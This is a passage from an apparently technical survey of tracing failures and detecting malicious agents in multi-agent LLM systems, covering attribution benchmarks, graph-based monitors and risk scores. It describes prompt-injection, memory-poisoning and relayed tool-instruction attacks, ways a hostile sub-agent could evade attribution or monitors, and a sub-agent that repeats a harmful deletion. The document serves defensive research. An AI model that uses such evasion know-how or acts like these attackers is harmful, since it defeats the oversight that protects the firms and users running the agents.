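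In one Who&When run, the task was to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web sub-agent fetched a ranking at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The links run from step 12 to 16 to 19, so the error could have entered at any of these steps. The fetched table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the assistant had put the film ranked just below it in the top ten instead. *DeFA* identified step 16, which matches the human label. A method without the links could easily have picked step 19, where the wrong number appears, or attributed the error to the web sub-agent's search.

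The paper tested seven other methods on the same runs. One was *AgentRx* (2026), which checks a failed trace against the tools' specifications and the rules of the domain, and gives a judge the violations it finds. Another, ErrorProbe, looks for local anomalies and works backwards from the visible symptoms. These are the results with GLM-5.2 on all 184 Who&When runs, with the Pro sample in the last column:

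| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps | Exact step, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| *AgentRx* | 59.8% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
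| *DeFA* | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

The results with two other recent models are similar. *DeFA* found the exact step in 48.9% of Who&When runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 50.0% with Qwen3.8-Max, and was again the best method for identifying both the agent and the step.

Better models have helped some procedures much more than others. In Zhu and colleagues' results, pooled across splits, binary search with GPT-4o scored about 16%, even when it had the correct answer. With the three newer models it scored between 31.5% and 37.5%. Reading the whole trace at once improved only from about 12% to between 14.7% and 17.9%, yet it comes within one step of the label in nearly half of the runs. The model may often find the right episode but choose a neighbouring message, such as the request instead of the reply. If so, a good part of *DeFA*'s lead comes from choosing more precisely among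 the same few steps. When an answer within three steps counts as correct, its advantage nearly disappears, and with two of the three models another method does slightly better. This measure is too generous for short runs, though, because a window of three steps on either side covers most of an eight-step trace.

The paper also tested the method with parts removed. When the final model call received the same list of suspected steps without the links showing how the error spread, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, so the links help the model choose among steps already on the list. The list included the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, and with the links, the model chose it in about 63% of those runs.

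Long runs are still the main weakness of these methods. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the exact step 17.2% of the time, more often than the other methods did. Orchestrators that start many sub-agents will tend to produce runs that long or longer.

One experiment avoids the dispute over labels. Trace2Skill improves an agent's written instructions by analysing its failed and successful runs. When *DeFA* replaced its usual failure analysis, agents scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher on 100 new spreadsheet tasks, across four combinations of model and starting instructions. The largest gain was from 63% to 78%. This is good evidence that the diagnoses help repair agents, at least for spreadsheet work, whether or not they match the step a human would have chosen.

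### Small models trained to find the step

*DeFA* makes nearly nine calls to a large model for each trace. A cheaper approach is to train a small model for this one job. StepFinder turns each step's text and the name of its agent into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network then reads the sequence forwards and backwards, so that its assessment of a step takes account of what came before and after. A second part compares every step with every other and gives more weight to steps by similar agents. The step with the highest final score is the answer:

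score(t) = ℓ(t) + β × Δ(t) − γ × (t − 1) ÷ (T − 1)

ℓ(t) is the network's own score for step t, and Δ(t) measures how abruptly the content changes there. The last term is a penalty that grows from 0 at the first step to γ at the last step, T. Zhu and colleagues added it because a visible anomaly late in a run is often the consequence of an earlier mistake.

Training a network like this takes thousands of labelled failures, far more than human experts have produced, so Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them. The model started from a real failed run, made up a different course of events with a different error, and recorded where it had put that error. This produced 1,564 training runs for the algorithm-generated split and 2,604 for the hand-crafted one, all on tasks that do not appear in the test.

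StepFinder found the exact step in 29.6% of the algorithm-generated runs and 23.0% of the hand-crafted ones, compared with 20.1% and 7.5% for the best GPT-4o procedure on each split. The labelled step was among its top three suggestions in 60.3% of the algorithm-generated runs and 30.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The hand-crafted split has only 58 runs, so each run is worth 1.7 points and 23.0% is about 13 correct answers. On the algorithm-generated split, StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds per trace, about a fifth as long as the fastest GPT-4o procedure.

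StepFinder scores about 27.5% on the two splits combined, roughly half of what *DeFA* achieves with a large model. A firm with many failures could sensibly use a method like StepFinder to sort them and keep the slower method for the important ones.

*AgenTracer* (2025) gets its training labels partly by injecting faults into successful runs, as in Who&When Pro, and partly by repairing failed ones. For failed runs, a model proposes a small correction at each step and the system continues from there. The resulting tracer is a small language model with 8 billion parameters. *AgenTracer* reports that the tracer beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, two leading models of 2025, by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

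*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the trace to a language model and records its hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each step. The raw states are little use because the decisive step looks much like the steps around it. The method therefore selects the layers that best separate decisive steps from others, measures how far each step departs from the average in successful runs, and trains a second network on the result. The training set has 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs. On Who&When, *ReCast* beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 percentage points on the algorithm-generated split and 9.19 on the hand-crafted one. The agents themselves can run on closed models, because the hidden states come from a model that only reads the trace.

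All three tracers depend on labelled or artificially damaged runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) criticises this dependence as impractical and proposes learning from failed runs that have no step labels. The dependence could also reduce accuracy, because a tracer can learn what injected errors look like or where the people who made the data tended to put them.

### What a guess about position already scores

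Naagarajan and Streif raise an objection that applies to this whole line of work. If labels tend to fall in the same place, a rule that ignores the trace can score well. They test three such rules, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. To avoid favouring a rule by luck, they choose the best one on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and repeat this many times. A method's positional lift is its accuracy minus that of the best rule:

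L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

In the τ-bench test, a single agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. On three of the five sets of failed runs, always naming the last step was correct in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases. The best methods that Naagarajan and Streif tried on these sets scored 31%, 53% and 12%.

The positional rule of blaming the last step does so well because of how the failures were labelled. Most of them are omissions, in which the agent stops and hands the task back although it could still have completed it. No step in an omission makes success impossible, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11%). In such failures the label is nearer the middle of the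 run, and the rule does hardly better than chance.

The same convention lowered the judges' scores. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause. An open model, Mistral-Small-24B, also scored far below the last-step rule, with 41% on one airline set and 5% on another. When the researchers told the Mistral model that an omission is labeled at the point of giving up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, still below the last-step rule. Much of its apparent failure therefore came from using a different definition of where an omission occurs.

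Position matters less on Who&When, but still enough to change how good the published scores look. In the table below, each gain is a score minus the best positional rule's score, in percentage points. The last row gives the best published score that Naagarajan and Streif cite for each split.

| Exact step on Who&When | Algorithm-generated | Gain | Hand-crafted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best positional rule | 15.9% (first step) | | 12% (last step) | |
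| Best original result, 2025 | 25.5% | +10 | 8.8% | −3 |
| GPT-4o step by step, with the correct answer | 20.1% | +4 | 6.9% | −5 |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | +14 | 23.0% | +11 |
| Best published score | 51.6% | +36 | 28% | +16 |

On runs with an orchestrator and a fixed set of sub-agents, the best 2025 result was worse than always naming the last step. Newer methods keep a clear advantage, but on the hand-crafted split it is smaller than it appears from their raw scores.

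*DeFA* pools its results across algorithm-generated and hand-crafted runs, so the baseline must cover both. A rule that names the first step in algorithm-generated runs and the last step in hand-crafted ones would be right in about 27 of the 184 runs, or 14.7%. *DeFA* with GLM-5.2 scores 38 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large recent model, also scores 14.7% when it reads the whole trace at once, so it is no better at naming the exact step than a rule that doesn't use the trace's content.

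StepFinder's formula includes a term that favors early steps. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points on the algorithm-generated split and 2.9 on the hand-crafted one, which suggests that most of the score doesn't depend on this term. The rest of the network could still have learned from its training data where errors usually occur. StepFinder's gain on the hand-crafted runs is harder to explain by position, because the best simple rule there is to pick the last step, and the term favors early ones.

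The objection does not discredit every attribution method. Naagarajan and Streif also tried positional rules that take the length of the run into account. These scored higher than the simpler rules, but the specialised systems that had led by a wide margin stayed ahead. In their own tests on agent traces, however, no method was reliably better than a positional rule after they corrected for the number of comparisons. One published system, run with its official code, scored 15.1%, while always naming the first step scored 15.9%.

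Who&When Pro needs the same check, because its developers decide where each error goes. The *DeFA* tests used a sample chosen to cover a range of error positions, which should make any simple rule less accurate. In a run with seven steps, a random guess is still right about one time in seven.

### Failures that nobody has reported yet

Every score so far is for runs already known to have failed. Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest that detecting even an accidental failure is hard. They asked a model with 24 billion parameters whether τ-bench runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Success in τ-bench depends on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs can end with the same polite message.

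Their own detector compares the agent's hidden states with those from successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranks the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time (guessing would give 50%). If it is set to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, a quarter of the runs it flags are real failures when 5% of all runs fail, but only 6% are when 1% fail. They recommend using it to choose which runs people should review first.

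For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read in full 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from Who&When and another public collection. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A monitor that could see this evidence might have intervened in about 60 runs. However, the researchers knew that each run had failed and were looking for the reason. Successful runs may contain just as many contradictory results and ignored warnings, in which case a monitor that reacted to all of them would raise many false alarms.

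Most attribution methods would need changes before they could be used live. Step-by-step judging could be used as it is, because it never uses later steps. *DeFA* uses later steps to check whether an error spread, and StepFinder processes the trace in both directions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced StepFinder's two-way reader with a forward-only one, its accuracy on the hand-crafted runs fell from 23.0% to 9.2%, even though another part of the network could still compare all the steps.

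These benchmarks hardly test attribution against an attacker. Their failures are mostly unintentional mistakes on research questions, web tasks and programming problems. The injected errors in Who&When Pro are deliberate, but they imitate ordinary faults such as made-up facts and wrong tool settings, and were not designed to mislead an investigator. An attacker who controls a sub-agent can make attribution harder by wording its reports to look routine and timing the harmful step to fall where an investigator is unlikely to look.

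Researchers who select runs by whether the task failed may miss successful attacks. In the supplier example, the contract left the firm, but the purchasing team still received the correct prices, so the employee's task succeeded.

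## Experiments that plant a malicious agent and monitor the running system

Other studies avoid these gaps in the recorded failures by planting the attackers. The researchers build a team of agents, make some of them malicious, let them exchange messages, and have a detector identify the malicious ones. Because the researchers chose the attackers, the correct labels are not in dispute. The detector also works during the run, so it can try to stop the attack from spreading.

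### Teams with planted attackers

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern that most later work follows. All the agents receive the same question, often a multiple-choice one from a public test of common sense (CSQA) or academic knowledge (MMLU). Each agent answers alone, then reads the replies of the agents connected to it and answers again, usually for three rounds. A majority vote decides the team's answer. The connections form a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, or a random network. A typical team has eight agents, three of them attackers, as in a worked example by Yan and colleagues.

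The experiments use three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the attackers have standing instructions to argue for a wrong answer. In a memory attack, the researchers put false statements into the attackers' memory, and the attackers argue for the conclusions that follow from those statements. In a tool attack, the attackers find an instruction hidden in a tool's output and pass it on to the other agents.

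The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of agents that give a wrong or harmful response. It apparently excludes the planted attackers, since it starts at 0% in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, but it includes mistakes the attack did not cause. On the common-sense questions, about 29% of the answers from agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were wrong before any discussion, so a final rate of 29% means the defence has stopped the spread completely.

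The tool attacks show why messages between agents need monitoring. An instruction that a model refuses in a tool's output can evidently succeed when another agent repeats it. Wang and colleagues used planted instructions that had failed against GPT-4o-mini. At most about 4% of the agents followed these instructions before the discussion. After three rounds of hearing them from other agents, 26% to 48% did, depending on how the team was connected.

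Attackers had much less influence on school mathematics problems, where agents can check an argument by redoing the calculation. In a randomly connected team running on DeepSeek-V3, the share of wrong agents fell from 9% to 8% over three rounds on the mathematics problems but rose from 24% to 76% on the common-sense questions. Sub-agents' reports of what a web page or file contained are more like the common-sense questions, because the orchestrator usually can't check them independently.

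### How a graph detector finds and cuts off an agent

G-Safeguard treats the team as a graph, with a node for each agent and an edge for each communication link. After every round, it does the following:

1. A small language model turns each agent's replies so far into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. These numbers are the node's features.
2. It does the same for the messages sent over each link, and a further function merges them into one list for the edge.
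3. A graph neural network updates each node using the nodes that send messages to it and the content of those messages. Repeating this brings in information from agents further away.
4. A classifier turns each node's final numbers into a probability that the agent is an attacker.
5. The system removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent. A flagged agent can still receive messages, but in the next round nobody receives anything from it.

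In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are:

hᵢ(l) = COMB(hᵢ(l − 1), AGGR{ψ(hⱼ(l − 1), eᵢⱼ)})

pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ(L)))

Here hᵢ(l) is the network's representation of agent i after l updates, and eᵢⱼ represents the messages between agents i and j. ψ combines a neighbour's representation with its messages, AGGR pools the results over all agents that send messages to i, and COMB merges the pool with the network's previous representation of i. After L updates, f computes a score and σ converts it into a probability.

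The network learns from runs in which the attackers are labelled. Wang and colleagues produced these with teams running on GPT-4o-mini, then applied the trained detector to teams running on other models. The following results are for a star-shaped team running on DeepSeek-V3, with prompt injection on the common-sense questions:

| Agents with a wrong answer | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
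|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| G-Safeguard | 25% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

With the defence, the share of wrong answers rose by about four percentage points in the first round and then stayed level. The detector probably cut off many attackers based on their opening answers. Although it was trained on teams of eight, it also worked in larger teams without retraining. With 65 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 12% with the defence and 51% without it.

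The defence failed on one combination of model and attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku agents facing the tool attack. In all four arrangements, more of these agents followed the planted instruction with the defence than without it. In the star arrangement, the rate was 25% with the defence and 17% without. This may be because the detector cut off honest agents whose refusals would have influenced the others.

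### Learning without examples of attacks

A firm is unlikely to have many labelled attacks on its own agents, and the next attack may not resemble the ones it has. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore train a detector on clean runs only. For each agent, it combines the numbers representing the agent's own reply, the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole team. To get something that looks abnormal, they take a normal reply's numbers x and push them in a random direction:

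x̃ = x + α × ‖x‖ × u

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, u is a random direction of length 1, and α is 0.8, so the artificial attacker lies 80% of the reply's own length away from it. The network learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far from them. In use, it computes a suspicion score for each agent:

s(i) = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

N is the number of agents, zᵢ is the network's output for agent i, and sim measures how similar two outputs are. An agent is suspicious if it is unlike the rest of the team.

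Miao and colleagues report how often a detector ranks a compromised agent as more suspicious than an honest one, a measure called AUC. Guessing gives 50%. A team with three compromised and five honest agents has 15 possible pairs of one compromised and one honest agent, and an AUC of 80% means the detector ranks 12 of those pairs correctly. With GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard scored between 60% and 94%, depending on the attack and the arrangement of the agents. G-Safeguard, trained on labelled examples of the attacks, scored between 94% and 100%.

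That ranking reversed when G-Safeguard was tested on a kind of attack it had not been trained on. Trained on prompt injection and tested on a memory attack, it scored 60% to 64%, while BlindGuard scored 73% to 79%. A detector trained on known attacks can therefore be nearly perfect against them but only slightly better than guessing against another kind. This is probably the most important result in this line of work for anyone planning to use such a detector, because real attackers choose their own methods.

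BlindGuard also remained effective in two tests where attackers tried to avoid detection. In the first, the attackers imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one, and BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76% and 84%. In the second, one attacker behaved oddly to draw attention away from the others. In three of the four arrangements, between 17% and 19% of agents gave wrong answers after three rounds, compared with about 20% under G-Safeguard and 31% to 36% without a defence. Both tests used fairly simple tricks, and an attacker with access to the detector could presumably find better ones.

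Teams running on a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, were harder to protect. In a random network under prompt injection, 46% of agents were wrong after three rounds with BlindGuard, compared with 75% without a defence and 21% with G-Safeguard. The detector ranked agents about as well as before, so Miao and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to follow the attackers.

BlindGuard largely finds the agents that disagree with the rest, and much of its signal needs no training. Miao and colleagues tested this by applying the same similarity score directly to the text representations. In the memory attack on CSQA, the resulting AUC was at most five points lower than the trained detector's. Under prompt injection in a random network, the untrained score did slightly better.

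A detector that flags the agents least similar to the rest of the team can fail once an attack has spread. Suppose three attackers in a team of eight have persuaded two honest agents to give the same wrong answer. If agents with the same answer count as fully similar and all others as not similar at all, each of the five wrong agents has an average similarity of 5/8 to the team, and each of the three correct agents has 3/8. The detector would then rank the three correct agents as the most suspicious, so it has to act before most of the team adopts the attackers' answer.

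### Infected agents and the way back to the source

G-Safeguard's labels mark only the agents that the researchers attacked, but an honest agent that has accepted a false claim can keep repeating it after the attacker has been silenced. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these infected agents by letting attackers start the spread, then defending against either the attackers alone or both the attackers and the infected agents. When infected agents remained, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher in the memory attack and 30% higher in the tool attack.

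Their detector, INFA-Guard, gives every agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. An attacker is hostile from the start, whereas an infected agent changes, so the detector uses the agent's latest reply, the difference from its previous reply and the average of all its replies. It also has separate network branches for early and late rounds. Its training includes a penalty for calling an agent infected when nobody near it looks malicious:

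penalty(i) = P_inf(i) × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²

P_inf(i) is the probability that agent i is infected, and A and B are the highest attacker and infection probabilities among its neighbours. If P_inf(i) is 0.9 and both A and B are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.59. If A rises to 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues justify this with a short proof that an infected agent must have a malicious neighbour, because the infection has to reach it through some link. However, they count an agent as infected if it answered correctly at first and wrongly later. An agent can do that by making an ordinary mistake, without a malicious neighbour, so the proof holds for real infections but not for every agent they count as infected.

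After detection, INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of a trusted agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected agents. In a random network of GPT-4o-mini agents, the tool attack's success rate after three rounds was 67.5% without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For the memory attack, the rates were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%, respectively.

Part of that advantage may come from the rewriting model's ability to answer quiz questions rather than from detection. The rewriting model is GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and is instructed to give the correct answer, so it can raise the score by answering the question itself. This would not reliably help in the supplier example, because the model would have no information about whether the supplier really required a contract.

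PropGuard takes longer to act but tries to find the attack's origin. A fast scorer first uses only the agents' replies to select the three most suspicious points in the run, where a point is one agent in one round. A small language model called the inspector then explores outwards from each, either adding a connected point or stopping at each step. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by rewarding overlap with the attack's true path and applying a small penalty for each added point. Another model marks the harmful points. PropGuard identifies the sources from these marks, repairs the sources and reruns everything that depended on them.

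In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, a memory attack, the fast scorer's three suspects were all honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The inspector searched back from them and found every true attacker, but it also flagged one innocent agent. For a firm that wants to know where a failure began, this search is more useful than a list of agents that currently look bad. Replacing the learned search with one that always added the most suspicious neighbour raised the tool attack's success rate from 7.3% to 18.7%.

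### Attack success is not a detection rate

These papers mostly report how many agents ended up wrong, which is a poor guide to how well the detector identified the attackers. Miao and colleagues, for example, also tested DOMINANT, an older general-purpose method for finding unusual nodes in graphs. In a chain under prompt injection on CSQA, it had an AUC of 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 30%, nearly two-thirds of the reduction that BlindGuard achieved with an AUC of 80%.

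This is likely because each method had to flag exactly three agents. Cutting off three of eight agents at random isolates about one attacker on average, and it also leaves fewer links for the attack to use. Cutting off agents that aren't attackers can also do harm. In a random network under the memory attack on CSQA, the same older method raised the share of agents answering incorrectly from 24% to 34%.

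Information about false positives is thin:

| Detector | Training data | When it acts | Detection result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | After each round | Over 80% accuracy in teams with varied roles | No separate rate |
| BlindGuard | Clean runs | After each round | AUC of 60% to 94% | One for each missed attacker |
| INFA-Guard | Labelled attacks | After at least one round | Only the effect on the team | No separate rate |
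| PropGuard | Labelled attacks | After three rounds in the main tests | High share of true sources found | One innocent agent in a worked case |

G-Safeguard's accuracy is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. If accuracy is the share of all agents labelled correctly, labelling every agent honest would score 62.5% in a team of eight with three attackers. BlindGuard's false positives follow from its setup, in which Miao and colleagues always compromise exactly three agents and flag the three with the highest scores. For every attacker it misses, BlindGuard cuts an honest agent's links. In a team with no attackers, the same rule would always cut off three honest agents.

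Another version of the detector, the kind a firm would need, flags any agent that scores above a fixed threshold. Under prompt injection, it did about as well in three of the four arrangements as the version given the number of agents to flag. In the memory attack on agents arranged in a star, however, 16% of agents were wrong after three rounds, compared with 9% with the version given the number.

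Even a low error rate per agent can produce frequent false alarms across a team. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest agents each round, and its errors are independent across agents and rounds, it would flag at least one agent in about 34% of honest teams of eight after one round and in about 71% after three. A firm could measure its false-alarm rate fairly easily by running the detector over its own ordinary traces before allowing it to cut off any agent.

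The results also vary a great deal between papers. All four papers tested G-Safeguard against the tool attack in a random network of GPT-4o-mini agents, with these success rates after three rounds:

| Tested by | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26.2% | 3.3% | |
| Miao and colleagues | 39.8% | 5.1% | |
| Zhou and colleagues | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
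| Yan and colleagues | 48.3% | 25.3% | 17.7% |

Yan and colleagues followed the INFA-Guard paper's method for building teams and attacks, but INFA-Guard let through about eight times as many attacks in their tests as in the original paper. Differences in the sampled tasks or in training could explain this. The tests are also small. The task-level scores in their main results are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per setting, so a lead of five percentage points would be three tasks. PropGuard and INFA-Guard each come out ahead in the paper that introduced them, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either result.

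### Monitors that read or question messages

Other monitors do not learn from the shape of the team at all. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and they judge one piece of it at a time. Inspector (a different system from PropGuard's inspector) adds a reviewing agent that reads and corrects every message before delivery. Challenger tells the agents to question each other's work. AgentSafe checks who may send what to whom and what may enter an agent's memory. Yan and colleagues compared all of these in a random network of GPT-4o-mini agents, with the following attack success rates:

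| Defence | Prompt injection (CSQA) | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama Guard | 36.3% | 46.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 25.3% | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| Challenger | 49.3% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| AgentSafe | 45.3% | 25.0% | 43.7% |
| Inspector | 36.3% | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 27.3% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| PropGuard | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

AgentSafe helped against the tool attack but did almost nothing against false arguments, which attackers send through links they are allowed to use. Llama Guard's weak results are also unsurprising, since a persuasive wrong answer to a quiz question contains nothing unsafe. Qwen3Guard did much better, performing about as well as G-Safeguard on prompt injection and better than it on the tool attack. A monitor may therefore not need to analyse the whole network to be useful.

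Reviewing every message takes a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues found that Inspector's guard model read more than twice as much text as the agents it was protecting, whereas INFA-Guard's read about 7% as much. How much the reviewer helped depended on which model the agents ran on. GPT-4o as the reviewer reduced the attack success rate on CSQA from 59% to 27% for GPT-4o-mini agents, but only from 79% to 76% for agents running on the much larger Qwen3-235B.

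Asking the agents to be sceptical mostly delayed the attack's effect. In the same tests with Qwen3-235B, Challenger cut the share of wrong agents after the first round from 50% to 21%. The share then rose to 56% after the second round and 73% after the third, close to the 79% without a defence. The agents could question a claim when they first saw it, but the attackers kept repeating it and more of the other agents came to agree.

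Relying on sub-agents to check each other has a similar problem. In the *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* run described earlier, the orchestrator accepted a second sub-agent's verification even though that sub-agent had repeated the harmful deletion. A single run cannot show how often orchestrators do this, but neither that run nor the Challenger results support relying on an orchestrator's own doubts instead of a separate monitor.

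### From discussion groups to orchestrators

Most of this evidence comes from agents that all answer the same question, whereas an orchestrator gives its sub-agents different work. In the supplier example, the reader reports prices and the mail sub-agent reports that it has sent two messages. These reports would differ even if nothing were wrong, so a detector that looks for the agent unlike the others could flag the one with the most unusual job. No other agent has read the supplier's page, so there is also nothing to compare the reader's report with. The detector might instead need to compare each sub-agent with earlier runs of the same role, which these experiments don't test.

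Some evidence supports the detectors. Wang and colleagues gave agents different roles using CAMEL, a framework for role-playing agents, and still recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy. But the agents were discussing common-sense and academic questions, so a wrong answer could stand out against the right ones. In the star and tree arrangements, the agents were connected like an orchestrator and its sub-agents, but they didn't divide the work in the same way.

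The remedies transfer even less easily. When a detector cuts off one agent in a group of peers, the others can carry on, but cutting off an infected orchestrator stops the whole task. INFA-Guard replaces an infected agent with a trusted one by copying its entire setup, including its role, memory and tools. That does little harm among interchangeable peers, but replacing the mail sub-agent with a copy of the reader would leave the firm without an agent that can send mail.

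An orchestrator's run may also end before a round-based detector is ready. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method has to observe at least one round of dialogue. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. A team in a discussion can recover in later rounds, but in the supplier example the reader reports once, the orchestrator gives one order, and the contract is gone. PropGuard's rerun could correct the orchestrator's summary to the employee but could not bring back the contract. To prevent the loss, a monitor would have to check the order before the mail sub-agent carried it out.

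To catch some malicious sub-agents, a monitor needs to see more than their replies. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard judge agents by what they write to each other, so a sub-agent that accurately summarizes a page but also deletes a file gives them the same text as one that only summarizes the page. No amount of training can separate those two cases, because the monitor's input is identical in both (the indistinguishability limit). PropGuard's deeper search also uses the messages an agent received, its memory and its tool results. When Yan and colleagues restricted it to replies, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for the tool attack and from 7.7% to 25.7% for the memory attack. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the data a monitor receives can matter as much as its detection method.

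Even a full record of messages misses influence that travels another way, such as through a shared file or a web page that two sub-agents both read. INFA-Guard's rule about neighbours could then produce the wrong attribution. If it flags an infected agent that has no suspicious neighbour, it may clear that agent if the agent is far from any known attacker and its infection score isn't rising. Otherwise, it labels the most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or as infected. When the infection came through a file, clearing the agent leaves an infected agent running, and labelling the neighbour mislabels an innocent one.

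## Static risk scores of agents and how far they have been tested

The detectors in those experiments could act only after an agent had sent something suspicious. A static risk score is available before the first run, so a firm can use it to decide which agents to restrict, test thoroughly or watch closely. The score is useful only if it ranks the agents correctly.

### What goes into a score

Most scores start with the agent's tools and give more weight to tools that can change things than to tools that only read. The other common input is autonomy, meaning how much the agent may do without human approval. Some scores also include the sensitivity of the data, or provenance, meaning who wrote a tool or skill. For example, *STARS* (2026) rates a skill by its permissions, risky wording in its description and trust in its source.

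Delegation matters most in systems with an orchestrator, but there is no common way to account for it in a risk score. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) records whether an agent delegates to others but leaves this out of its score. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes interaction with other agents as one of ten equally weighted factors. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) scores each agent separately, then adds penalties along a graph of the agents' connections.

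### One score from a 17-agent inventory

Narayanan and Nagaraj write for banks, which already keep inventories of their statistical models and rank them by risk. Their score for an agent is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- I is impact, from 1 to 10: the worst harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do. The manager who owns the business line sets it and the chief risk officer countersigns.
- A is autonomy, from 1 (a human approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions).
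- T adds up a weight for each tool: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for a write that can be undone and 5 for one that can't. It stops at 20.

The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those scoring at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

The simulated inventory has 17 agents. The trade-execution orchestrator has I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, so its score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2. If the bank removed one tool that makes irreversible writes, T would fall to 8 and the score to 33.2, which is still Tier 1. With no tools at all, the orchestrator would score 30 and remain in Tier 1, although it could no longer trade. The capital reporter starts at 29.0, so if it has such a tool, losing it would lower its score to 27.0 and move it to Tier 2.

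A careful assessor would also lower the orchestrator's impact rating, because a 10 means direct write access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. If the rating fell to 5, the level for recommendations that a person acts on, the score would be 18.2. The permission changes the score by 2 points, and the manager's revised opinion changes it by another 15. Most of this score therefore comes from a human judgment about harm, and only a small part from the configuration file.

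Narayanan and Nagaraj prove only that tools add at most 8 points to an agent's score, too few to reach Tier 2 without points from impact and autonomy. They claim the stronger result that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier. But by the published values, seven of the 17 agents would drop a tier if they had no tools. Even 14 tools that only read internal data would lift an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 from 12.6 to 15.4, and into Tier 2.

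In the supplier example, with invented but plausible ratings, the formula gives the reader (I = 2, A = 5, one tool for reading web pages) a score of 6.4, which puts it in Tier 3. The mail sub-agent (I = 7, A = 5, one tool for reading files and one for sending mail) scores 23.2, which puts it in Tier 2. This is a sensible ranking of the damage each could do. But under the paper's rules, Tier 1 agents must pass prompt-injection tests while Tier 3 agents need only a check on their outputs, so the reader would get the lightest testing even though the attack enters through it.

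### Sums, maxima and products

Three example agents show how much a risk score depends on the way it combines its inputs. The indexer comes from the bank inventory, the mail sub-agent comes from the supplier example, and the payment sub-agent is invented. The tool weights come from Narayanan and Nagaraj.

| Agent | Sum of tool weights | Highest tool weight | Highest weight × autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
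| Indexer: 60 read-only tools, a human approves every action | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payment sub-agent: one payment tool, four drafting tools, a human approves every action | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Mail sub-agent: reads files and sends mail, no review | 5.5 | 5 | 25 |

Adding up tool weights can let many harmless permissions outweigh one dangerous one, and Narayanan and Nagaraj designed their formula to prevent this. The indexer ranks eleventh of the 17 agents under their formula. If they had added the tool weights to I × A, it would have ranked eighth, above the agents for collateral valuation, document classification and limit alerts.

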